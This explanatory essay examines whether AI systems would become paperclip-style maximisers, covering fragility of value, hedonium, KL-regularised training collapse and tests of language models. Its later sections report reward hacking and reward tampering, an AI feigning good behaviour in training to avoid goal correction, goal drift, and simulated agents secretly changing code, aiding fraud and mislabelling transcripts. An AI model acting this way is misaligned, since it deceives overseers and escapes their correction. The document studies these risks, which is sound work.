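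A long list can follow from a short rule, as the digits of pi do. Arbital gives a counting argument against expecting this of human values. There are 2⁸⁰ times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as of 990, so fewer than one 1,000-byte string in 10²⁴ can be shortened by at least ten bytes. However, the argument is about strings chosen at random, whereas human values were produced by evolution and culture, and a fairly simple pattern might run through them.

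Failed attempts to find the pattern are better evidence. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber to getting better at compressing what one perceives. Most people find that both leave out things they care about, though this doesn't prove that the next attempt will fail.

Factual reasoning seems to have a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Evolution shaped people to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how the planets move. If values have no such core, an AI could behave well in every familiar situation and badly in a new one, even though it understood the new situation perfectly.

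The thesis covers only objectives that state the goal directly. An instruction like "Do what these people would want if they thought about it carefully" can be short because the AI would get the missing detail by studying the people. Arbital makes an exception for goals like this, but notes that nobody yet knows a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observing them. So even if the first two premises are correct, they rule out only writing the complete goal by hand, and the AI could still be made to learn it.

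### Leaving out boredom

Yudkowsky's best-known example of fragility is a mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition. It replays "a single highly optimized experience" forever because even the second-best experience scores slightly lower, which is the same reason the paperclip maximiser makes no statues.

Now suppose the best hour scores 100 points, and we put boredom back by adding one clause to the objective that halves the score of an experience each time it recurs. Once the mind has had the best hour, a repeat is worth only 50 points, so it has every other experience worth more than 50 before it repeats anything. If there are a million of these, it has a million different hours first.

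A designer who remembers to include a clause about boredom also has to decide what counts as a repeat. If only repeats within one life count, the best world might be one excellent and varied century of life, copied into as many brains as the available matter can support. Some people would find this as bleak as the repeated hour, while others would point out that nobody in any of the copies is bored.

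Yudkowsky describes two other omissions. In the first, a mind wants the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but doesn't care whether there are any discoveries, lovers or friends. In the second, a mind makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He says he doesn't know whether the second is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. Arbital similarly suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value, rather than the 95% one might have hoped for.

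### Two meanings of "slightly wrong"

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith reports an objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace that these examples are all rather specific ways of being slightly wrong. Each example deletes a whole component of value, and other small errors do much less harm. Suppose the true objective gives every possible world a score from 0 to 100, and the AI's version is never off by more than one point for any world. The AI chooses the world that its version scores highest. At worst, its version scores that world one point too high and the best world one point too low, so the chosen world's true score is at most two points below the best world's. This limit holds however powerful the AI is.

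Fragility therefore requires an objective that is badly wrong somewhere, even if it is right almost everywhere. Deleting boredom from the objective is such an error. It hardly changes the scores of ordinary lives, which contain plenty of variety anyway, but it makes the score for one hour repeated endlessly far too high.

A powerful search tends to find such errors. Suppose the AI's objective is right except for one world in a billion, and it wrongly gives each of those worlds 101 points. If people check a million worlds at random, they have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. But an AI that searches all the worlds will always choose one of those it scored wrongly.

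Writers on AI safety call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. As Carlsmith describes the argument, a slightly wrong objective may track the true one among familiar options but not in a much larger space. The world that scores highest on the wrong objective may be no better than one chosen at random. He doesn't think this proves that an objective has to be exactly right, and he wants a much fuller account of when and why the two objectives diverge. Designers can't check that their errors stay small in worlds that nobody has imagined, so they can't count on the two-point limit.

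### Hedonium

Some people would welcome a uniform world if the repeated pattern were a good one. Classical utilitarians measure a world by its total pleasure minus its total suffering, so for them the best use of matter is probably hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Carlsmith says a decent number of people, including several of his friends, accept values that allow endless repetition of the best experiences. Yudkowsky would consider such values a disaster.

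The case for hedonium can start from ordinary morality. Relieving a child's pain matters just as much if doctors have already relieved the same pain in a million other children. If pleasure works the same way, each happy moment adds as much value as the one before, even if the moments are all alike. Hedonium looks dull only to someone imagining it from outside, since every moment in it feels as good as a moment can. And if a varied civilisation produced a thousandth as much pleasure from the same matter, choosing it would mean giving up 99.9% of the possible happiness.

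Many people reject the first step because they value things besides pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives. He expected most people to refuse it because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. A utilitarian can reply that people refuse out of attachment to the lives they already have. That may explain some refusals, but it doesn't show that the attachment is a mistake.

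It is also unclear whether exact copies of an experience add value. If a second identical moment adds nothing, a galaxy of hedonium is worth no more than one moment of it. Small variations would avoid this problem, but then somebody has to decide how much variation is enough.

Even a convinced utilitarian should worry about choosing the wrong pattern. If the theory of consciousness behind it were mistaken, the galaxy might end up with no feeling in it and nobody left to notice the mistake. Carlsmith wonders whether utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", would see each other as paperclip maximisers. Anyone undecided has a reason to wait, because a varied civilisation could turn itself into hedonium later but could not reverse the change.

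### What the paperclip image adds

Carlsmith thinks the paperclip maximiser makes the fourth premise, about how AI systems will behave, look more secure than it is. The example relies on several undefended assumptions. One is that the AI's utility is linear in resources, so it lacks the restraint that diminishing returns can bring. Another is that the AI cares as much about paperclips in a billion years as about paperclips now, whereas an AI that cared only about the next month would have no use for distant galaxies.

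The maximiser also has just one goal, whereas an AI might, like people, have many goals that interact in complicated ways. And the maximiser's goal is to make the same object again and again, which makes its world seem boring as well as worthless.

Dropping these last two assumptions may not help much. Carlsmith points out that the digits of pi and the static on a screen never repeat, but filling the galaxies with either would be no improvement. An AI with a hundred goals might share none of them with people. If it did value friendship a little, it might still get more of what it wanted by spending its resources on the other ninety-nine. A world divided among many AIs could have the same problem, with one making paperclips, another staples and another drawing pins. Carlsmith is unsure, though, whether AIs sharing a world would simply divide it up this way.

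In the paperclip story, the AI's values are very far from human ones, and this is the assumption that matters most for objectives that are almost right. People and paperclip maximisers would disagree about what to do with the world even if neither optimised very hard, because a fairly good world for people contains few paperclips. Carlsmith compares this with an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In most situations it would do much what a properly helpful AI would do, and it is far from obvious how hard it would have to optimise before the two behaved very differently. Designers who try to build in good values are more likely to end up with an AI like this than with a paperclip maximiser, and we can learn little about it from the paperclip story.

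### Whether one person's best world would suit another

If small differences in values are disastrous under strong optimisation, the problem should arise between people too. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the railway lines of the San Francisco area, which share track for several stations and then run to towns on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, partly because people built them to fit familiar cases. If people pursued them without limit, one might lead to a universe full of rats on heroin, and another to everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

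Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who give priority to preventing suffering, are another example. They often think alike and write for the same blogs, but the classical utilitarian's best world is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's may be empty.

Carlsmith takes this reasoning to the deliberately absurd conclusion that people can't trust even their own future selves, because reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would.

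One way to avoid it is to say that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Another is to say that some of people's desires saturate, so nobody has to push them to extremes, but then designers might be able to make an AI's desires saturate too. Fragility may also be weaker than the general argument suggests. That would be good news about AI systems whose values are close to human ones, but much less reassuring about AI in general, because people share bodies, genes and upbringings that AI systems lack.

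### Curiosity, truth and freedom as goals

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops AI models, thinks a different simple goal could work. In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, published in Chinese translation by 钛媒体 as *马斯克最新访谈*, he names truth-seeking and curiosity as the foundations of safe AI. He argues that a curious AI would want to support humanity to see what becomes of it, because a future in which people settle other planets is more interesting than a universe without people.

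Musk's argument for truth-seeking comes from HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to hide it from them, and concludes that it can do both by delivering them dead. Musk takes this to mean that developers should never force an AI to accept contradictions or to lie. This is sensible advice, but a paperclip maximiser has no contradictory orders, and it can be scrupulous about facts because accurate beliefs help it make paperclips. An AI that wanted true beliefs for their own sake wouldn't necessarily need people either, since it could calculate digits of pi for as long as it had computers.

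The argument for curiosity compares only two options, a universe with people and a universe without them. The AI would have many others, and it would choose the one it found most interesting for the resources it used. It might learn more by turning the Earth into laboratories, or by inventing a thousand new species. If it found people fascinating, a few thousand of them or a set of recordings might be enough. It might also put people through terrible experiences to see how they reacted, as curious scientists experiment on mice.

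An AI that measured interest by surprise could satisfy its goal with coin tosses. Schmidhuber's goal was meant to avoid this by rewarding progress in compression, so that an agent gains from noticing a pattern and gets nothing from pure noise. Yudkowsky's counter-example is a machine that encrypts a simple message and then reveals the key. Suppose the message is a million zeros and the key has 128 bits. Without the key, the data look like a million coin tosses. With the key, the agent can describe all the data in a short program, so it gains nearly a million bits of compression at once. It can then repeat this with a new key, so although its goal sounds like a love of discovery, its best world may be a repeated pattern of encryption machines.

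Yudkowsky argues that a maximiser explores only as far as doing so serves its objective. This doesn't directly refute Musk, who wants an AI that values curiosity for its own sake. But it implies that intelligence alone won't produce such curiosity, so designers would have to specify it, with all the difficulties above.

Musk seems doubtful that AI would be so attentive. In 钛媒体's translation of the same interview, he says that an AI a million times more intelligent than people would probably not care about them. He expects it to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees, leaving them to live in their own habitat. But if the AI doesn't care about people, its curiosity can't be what protects them. Being treated like chimpanzees might not protect them either, since people have cleared a lot of chimpanzee habitat.

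He raised another possibility in an interview for *Tablet* magazine's podcast on 1 December 2026. In the Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls with approval a suggestion he heard years ago at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, that AI should maximise humanity's total freedom of action, letting people do as they like so long as they don't harm others.

Maximising total human freedom is a better goal than maximising paperclips, since it requires people to exist. But it is still a total, so the AI would look for whatever arrangement of people and options gave the most freedom per unit of resource. If it measured freedom by counting options, someone choosing between a trillion barely different drinks would count as freer than someone choosing between ten careers. The designers could prevent this by specifying which options matter and how much, but that would require much of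 the long description of human values that the simple goal was supposed to replace.

### Whether a good future is a narrow target

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, asks a related question: if civilisation survives, how likely is it to end up with something close to the best future it could have? A summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compares this to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large and easy to see, or if the crew navigate well. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the island is small, meaning that only a narrow range of possible futures comes close to the best one.

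Part of their argument treats the value of a future as several factors multiplied together. Suppose there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Their product averages about 0.03 and has less than a one in a thousand chance of exceeding 0.5. If the value were the average of the factors instead, it would exceed 0.5 half the time. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether failure in one respect spoils success in the others. It does in Yudkowsky's examples, where a world without consciousness loses everything else that was good about it.

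*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the factors in this model never fall below zero, so the model cannot rate any future as worse than an empty one. A future full of suffering clearly could be worse. The model may therefore understate how badly things could go, even if it is right that the best outcomes are rare.

How narrow the range of near-best futures is also depends on the moral view. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a view "fussy" if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best. Views on which value is linear in resources tend to be fussy. If hedonium is the best use of matter, a civilisation that fills a thousand galaxies with happy and varied lives might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. A view with an upper limit on value can be much easier to satisfy, because one flourishing planet might already be close to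 the limit.

Forethought illustrates the stakes by supposing, for example, an 80% chance of survival, followed by a future that achieves 10% of the possible value. The expected value is then 8% of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it by 2 percentage points, to 10%, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it by 72 points, to 80%, which is 36 times the gain.

A future far below the best possible one could still be very good. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* makes this point about a future with only a hundred-thousandth of the greatest possible value. Our own world with all its pain removed could fall equally far short. Yudkowsky, by contrast, claims that most futures would contain almost nothing worth having. MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right that near-perfect futures are hard to reach even if many futures would be pleasant.

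According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill recommends working towards viatopia, his term for a temporary state of society from which people could still steer towards a near-best future. He does not conclude that people should settle on a description of the ideal world and aim for it.

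## Whether training could produce such an agent, and what tests of current systems show

The paperclip story starts with a finished agent. For training to produce one, an AI system would have to end up with a goal that rewards copies of some simple thing, and pursue it consistently for a long time. Developers train modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs score well, so any goals a system has are a by-product of training rather than something the developers wrote in. Researchers have made theoretical arguments about which goals are likely to result, and have run some tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents.

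### Whether greater intelligence makes goals simpler

In 2024 the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a case for expecting squiggles. It was his own reconstruction of Yudkowsky's view, and he did not endorse it.

Ngo starts from the idea that becoming more intelligent involves compressing what one knows. An astronomer who knows the law of gravity can work out where the planets will be from a few numbers, without memorising long tables. Ngo then suggests that the simplest goals add up the scores of many separate parts and apply almost everywhere. Limiting the goal "as many squiggles as possible" to one room makes it more complex, even if it sounds more modest, because the goal then needs a definition of a room, which depends on human conventions and has awkward cases such as balconies and tents. If an AI's ideas keep getting more compressed as it becomes more intelligent, its goals should too,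 until its goal is something like making squiggles. A goal that scores separate parts by the same rule everywhere and adds up the scores also comes close to meeting the conditions under which one repeated pattern is best.

Ngo argues that an AI that knew it was in training might behave well whatever its goal was, so that people would trust it and not change that goal. Training responds only to behaviour, so it would then do nothing to correct goals that were drifting in this way.

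Ngo sees a human parallel in utilitarians, who start out with ordinary values such as honesty, dignity and kindness and come to see them all as rough guides to welfare. A few end up wanting to fill the universe with hedonium. But as one reader pointed out, people who say they want this still raise families and listen to complicated music. Ngo agreed that most of them are not fully committed, but still finds it striking that they care about hedonium at all.

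A goal can be described more briefly without changing. In an example from one of Ngo's critics, a simple AI has to pick one of the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Once it learns what an even number is, it can store the goal more compactly, but it still chooses from the same five numbers. Similarly, an AI that wanted people to flourish might find a more compact way of thinking about flourishing and still want people to flourish.

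Ngo replies that some goals can't survive a change of theory intact. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat might want to reach its edge. After learning the truth, he could keep the same goal only by imagining a false world in which the edge exists. He would more naturally switch to a simpler goal, such as reaching the poles or going into space. This is de Blanc's translation problem again, with the added claim that translated goals tend to be simpler. The claim is plausible for goals that depend on a mistake, but it is less clear why an AI would simplify a goal that its new theory could still express.

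Another critic observed that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more things than a single-celled paramecium, and a mathematician may want to prove theorems that most people can't understand. A more intelligent mind might store each idea more compactly but hold more ideas.

Ngo also has doubts about compression, because heavily compressed knowledge is slow to use. In principle, all of chemistry follows from the basic laws of physics, but even a superintelligence would save time by remembering some chemistry. He therefore makes the weaker claim that a more intelligent mind organises its ideas better. For example, a park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers the facts about each animal, but can now see how they fit together. Ngo accepts that nobody can yet justify this claim rigorously.

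Goals might also change less than beliefs, because reality doesn't correct goals the way it corrects mistaken beliefs. Ngo thinks this makes only a small difference, since an agent with many conflicting goals has trouble acting consistently and so has a reason to resolve the conflicts.

He takes more seriously the possibility that an AI would resist the drift, because a simplified goal would serve its existing goals badly. Bostrom used the same reasoning to explain why a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal. An AI with a hundred goals would have as much reason to keep them all, if it noticed the drift and could stop it.

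Yudkowsky guessed that the chance of squiggles was one in four, and added that the figure didn't seem wrong by more than one or two orders of magnitude. If that applies to the odds, the probability could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 97%. He also said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than human ones. For example, training might create preferences much faster than evolution did, and many of them might survive when the AI reflected on what it wanted.

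### Whether an advanced AI has to be a maximiser

Some writers have argued that any sufficiently capable AI would behave like a maximiser, because any other kind of agent could be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps it has its apple back and is three pence poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Mathematicians have proved that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, one of which rules out circular preferences like these, it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. These writers argue that if competent agents avoid exploitation, they will meet the conditions.

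The philosopher Adam Bales finds a gap at each stage. One of the four conditions, continuity, implies that a small enough risk of something bad is worth taking for a likely gain. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, and another to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance. This may be unwise, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, and nobody has found a way to exploit it as reliably as the trader exploits the fruit-swapper.

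Avoiding exploitation also takes effort that might do more good elsewhere. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent, yet such companies survive fierce competition. A trader can exploit circular preferences only if he knows about them and has the right goods to offer. An AI might lose far more by knowing too little about the stock market than by having a few inconsistent preferences, so its developers could reasonably work on improving its market knowledge instead.

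Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can always write one that gives a point for doing exactly what the agent did and nothing for anything else. So we can't predict anything from the claim that an AI will maximise expected utility until we know something about its utility function. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation probably pushes AI somewhat towards behaving like a maximiser, particularly in situations where exploitation is likely.

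Even if the argument worked completely, it wouldn't show that an agent would want only paperclips. An agent could meet all four conditions and want a world with a hundred kinds of things in it, with diminishing returns from each, because a goal can be consistent without being simple.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that an agent with one overriding goal couldn't cope with the real world. Evolution gave animals many separate preferences that rule out bad options in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry without having to work out the consequences of swallowing it. Language models pick up something similar from human writing, in which cruel or bizarre suggestions are rare. The paper argues that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because almost nothing in its training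 text, apart from discussions of Bostrom's example, makes that a plausible next step.

An agent that judged every option only by how many paperclips it would produce would lose this advantage. To remove all obstacles to production, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, along with every remedy for each and how the remedies interact. Metal beams, for example, keep out termites but can rust. The number of combinations grows so fast that no physically possible computer could check them all. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem.

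No agent could find the perfect plan, but a paperclip maximiser only has to choose the best of the plans it has considered. Chess programs beat every human player without examining every possible game. Mining companies use rules of thumb to deal with rust and termites. An agent could likewise learn which rules led to more paperclips, and those rules need not include any concern for people.

The point about human writing is stronger, but it mainly concerns the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which can make an answer common even if it was very unlikely at first.

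### How training can collapse onto one answer

In this later stage, the model produces answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y) and the reward for it is r(y), the average reward is the sum of p(y)r(y) over all the answers. The probabilities add up to 1, so the average can never exceed the highest reward. It equals the highest reward only if the model gives all its probability to the best answer, or shares it among answers that tie for best. The same arithmetic applies to the paperclip maximiser, which allocates matter instead of probability and so fills the Earth with the best pattern. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this objective causes the collapse of the variety that a model learns in its first stage of training.

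In an experiment reported in 2021, Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a language model for any text that contained the word "Paris". Many different sentences would have qualified, and a second mention earned nothing extra, but the model ended up mentioning Paris as often as it could.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p₀(y) is the original probability of an answer, the new objective is

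average reward − β × Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)),

where Σ means a sum over all the answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

Moving a little probability to answer y changes this objective at a rate of r(y) − β ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β. As with the clips and statues under diminishing returns, the rate is the same for every answer at the best split. Rearranging gives

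p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The more an answer's share has already grown, the less the model gains by increasing it further.

How much variety survives depends on β. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and the original model gives the better one only 1% of the time.

| Penalty strength β | Share of the better answer | Share of the other answer |
|---|---|---|
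| 0.1 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 0.002 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Training hardly changes anything when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, an advantage of one hundredth of a point is enough to turn a rare answer into almost the only one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets such training as updating a belief on evidence. The original odds of 1 to 99 are the starting belief, and the reward supplies the evidence, which at β = 0.001 favours the better answer by about 22,000 to 1.

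Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the original model could give keeps some probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula and reach the opposite conclusion. They consider two answers that the original model is equally likely to give. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Their definition of collapse is more useful, because the other answer will never appear in practice even though it keeps some probability.

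Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem by one correct method 15% of the time and by another 1% of the time, and each correct solution earns 1 point. After training, the first method is still 15 times as likely as the second, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio. If those are the only two correct methods and wrong answers have almost disappeared, the shares are about 94% and 6%.

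GX-Chen and colleagues also checked the formula in a small simulation with two groups of good answers, one with a higher reward but a lower starting probability. The formula predicted that the more likely group would switch at a β of about 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

Ordinary quality checks can miss the collapse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that each answer from a collapsed model may be excellent, so a test that scores answers one at a time shows only improvement. To find the collapse, a test must compare many answers to the same question. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites several studies that have done this with language models, including a 2025 conference paper called "Base models beat aligned models at randomness and creativity". Base models have had only the first stage of training.

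### What a collapsed model has in common with a maximiser

The collapse shows that maximising a simple total can remove variety from a real system, even when the alternatives are nearly as good. But the variety is lost among the model's answers to a given question. A model that always answers a question the same way can still give a different answer to each new question, and the mathematics doesn't imply that it wants anything. The model that kept mentioning Paris had acquired a habit that earned rewards, and it made no plans to spread the word beyond its answers.

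People also often want a single answer. A calculator that gave varied answers to the same sum would be useless. One researcher argued that developers who want ten different answers should reward the model for differing from its earlier ones, rather than rely on closeness to the original model for variety. The same change turned 89 identical tiles into 21 different shapes.

Several other changes to training also preserve variety:

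- GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of each good answer by an amount that exactly makes up for its original rarity. All the good answers then end up equally likely. In their experiments with language models and with models that design molecules, this improved both quality and variety.
- *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the reward for each outcome by the model's current probability of producing it, so common outcomes earn less. Without a penalty, the probabilities end up proportional to the rewards. In the example above, the two answers would have shares of about 50.3% and 49.7%.
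- *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* proposes a rule under which a reward changes the model only so far as the model failed to predict it. In the post's example, an agent can eat pizza for 10 points or tamper with its own reward for 100. Even after trying the second option, the agent doesn't collapse onto it.

Developers can therefore choose how much variety to keep, at least in the answers they can test. But varied answers aren't proof that a model has varied goals, because an agent with a one-term objective could learn to give many different answers if doing so earned rewards.

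### Tests of bounded and balanced goals

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested more directly whether language models pursue one quantity without limit. They gave four simple tasks to two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. After every step, the model received the current figures and its reward as text.

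In one task, two models had to keep a single quantity near a target despite random changes, and both largely succeeded. In another, they had to harvest food that grew back. One model harvested somewhat too much and slowed the regrowth, but never used up the supply. The other let the food build up and then harvested too little.

The models did much worse when they had to manage two quantities. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini was supposed to keep A and B near their targets. At step 31 it added 15 units to B, which was already about 300 above its target. It then added 20, 25 and so on, with a few interruptions, until it was adding 325 at a time. By step 99, B was 10,984 units above its target.

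The last of the four tasks offered diminishing returns on two quantities, A and B, and limited the total the model could take at each step, so the best plan was to keep the two roughly balanced. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even choices, but from the eleventh step it took ten units of A and none of B each time, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance improved the results considerably, but not every time. In one attempt with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with five units of each, then took one fewer unit of A at every step until it was taking only B.

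Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway maximisers and suggest that language models may be biased towards pursuing one objective without limit. They note that the failures often came after a period of success, while the models still had plenty of room to store the record of earlier steps. They consider a possible cause in training, where developers add up different rewards without applying diminishing returns.

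*BioBlue* also considers a simpler explanation, which it calls self-imitation. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and after 10, 15, 20 and 25, the obvious next number is 30. The amounts in these examples fit this explanation better than maximisation. An agent maximising B would have had no reason to add only 15 units at step 31, since the simulation later accepted 325. In another attempt, GPT-4o mini drifted far past the target by adding only three or four units at a time. The model also kept A within ten units of its target in all the steps that *BioBlue* prints from the runaway attempt, so it was still doing that half of the task.

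The pattern in the balancing task is harder to interpret. A model that takes ten units of A at every step is acting as a maximiser of A would, but the even slide from 5 and 5 to 0 and 10 also looks like a sequence that the model was continuing. Hiding the record of earlier choices could separate the two explanations. A model with a real preference for A should keep taking it, while one that was copying its earlier choices should lose the pattern.

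*BioBlue* presents selected failures without comparing overall scores, and some attempts went well to the end. It shows that an instruction to balance two goals did not reliably control small models over 100 steps. It provides little evidence that the models had a goal of their own, and newer models are far more capable.

### Whether failures are consistent or erratic

A paperclip maximiser would fail people in a consistent way, always in the direction of more paperclips. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the mistakes of language models are. They split the average error into two parts:

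error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. In the paper, error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, its mistakes have no consistent direction.

To illustrate the measure, suppose a kitchen scale reads 6 grams too high on average, with a variance of 4. The average squared error is 36 + 4, or 40, and a tenth of it comes from variance. After a repair, the scale reads only 1 gram too high on average with the same variance, so the error falls to 5, and four fifths of it comes from variance. The repaired scale is much more accurate, but most of its remaining error is erratic.

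Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times. Multiple-choice questions need a version of the measure that works with probabilities, but the idea is the same.

The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more erratic its mistakes were, partly because harder questions take longer. To allow for that, Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question. Answers that took more reasoning than usual were considerably more erratic than those that took less, although about as many were correct. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, whereas an agent protecting a single goal should have a consistent view of being switched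 off.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer mistakes of every kind. Their mistakes were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, although this trend was noisy.

In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model learns the right goal faster than it learns to pursue it reliably. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the models larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they do learn the goal faster.

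Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They add that a system that generates text does not naturally act as an optimiser. In their view, only a tiny fraction of its possible behaviours would optimise a fixed goal, so developers would have to work hard to produce an optimiser. But only a tiny fraction of possible systems write good English, and training still produces them. Developers are also working hard to make AI agents that pursue goals effectively, because such agents are useful.

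The measure is based on mistakes in tasks with known right answers, so it doesn't show whether a model has a consistent goal. A paperclip maximiser that didn't know which of five alloys was strongest might guess differently each time, and its errors would look erratic even though its goal never changed. A model with no goals could also repeat the same misconception every time and count as perfectly coherent.

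Variance also falls when an agent checks its work. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. For the repaired scale, averaging 32 readings would cut the variance from 4 to 0.125, and its share of the error from 80% to about 11%. An agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again, as the researchers point out, but it can compare several plans before it acts.

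They also think that their tasks rewarded more or less the right thing. Where the training objective is wrong, they worry that consistent error would make up most of the remaining error as models improve, because training would remove the other kinds. In the familiar version of the paperclip story, the designers specify a bad goal of this sort. The results therefore make it seem less likely that the tested models have a stable unintended goal, but they provide little evidence about a very capable system with a badly chosen objective.

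### Reward as a goal

Training might produce a simple goal unrelated to squiggles. In reinforcement learning, an AI that wanted high rewards for their own sake would score well on almost any task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such goals. One AI might want a high reward for its current task, another might want training to reinforce each of its actions, and a third might want developers to deploy it. The post argues that training could favour all three because they are simple and lead to good scores in many settings, and it reports early signs of similar motives.

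How closely such an AI would resemble a paperclip maximiser depends on the scope of its goal. An AI that cared only about the reward for its current task would be like the one that had ten minutes to deliver milk, while an AI that wanted the largest possible total reward over all future time would be like the agent that kept enlarging its own paperclip counter.

Experiments confirm that models learn to exploit flawed rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four games with built-in loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or influence the model's own evaluation. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being told to.

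This could still be a habit rather than a goal. A pupil who copies homework may want high marks, or may just have found that copying works. To tell the difference, researchers would have to close the old loophole and open an unfamiliar one. A model whose goal was reward would search for a new way to get it, whereas one with only a habit would try the old trick or give up.

Evidence of a stable goal would also have to come from long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* that an agent's goals can shift gradually while it works without supervision, with only subtle changes in its behaviour. A paperclip maximiser would have to keep pursuing paperclips through thousands of different tasks, including tasks where doing so earned it a lower reward.

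Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes four failures in more realistic settings. In simulations of high-stakes work, AI agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later results, and coached people to reveal confidential information. The company presents these as early warning signs, not as real incidents. They show that models sometimes act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and with some skill. But the four failures share no obvious goal, and an agent that helps someone commit fraud may simply be too willing to do what that person asks.
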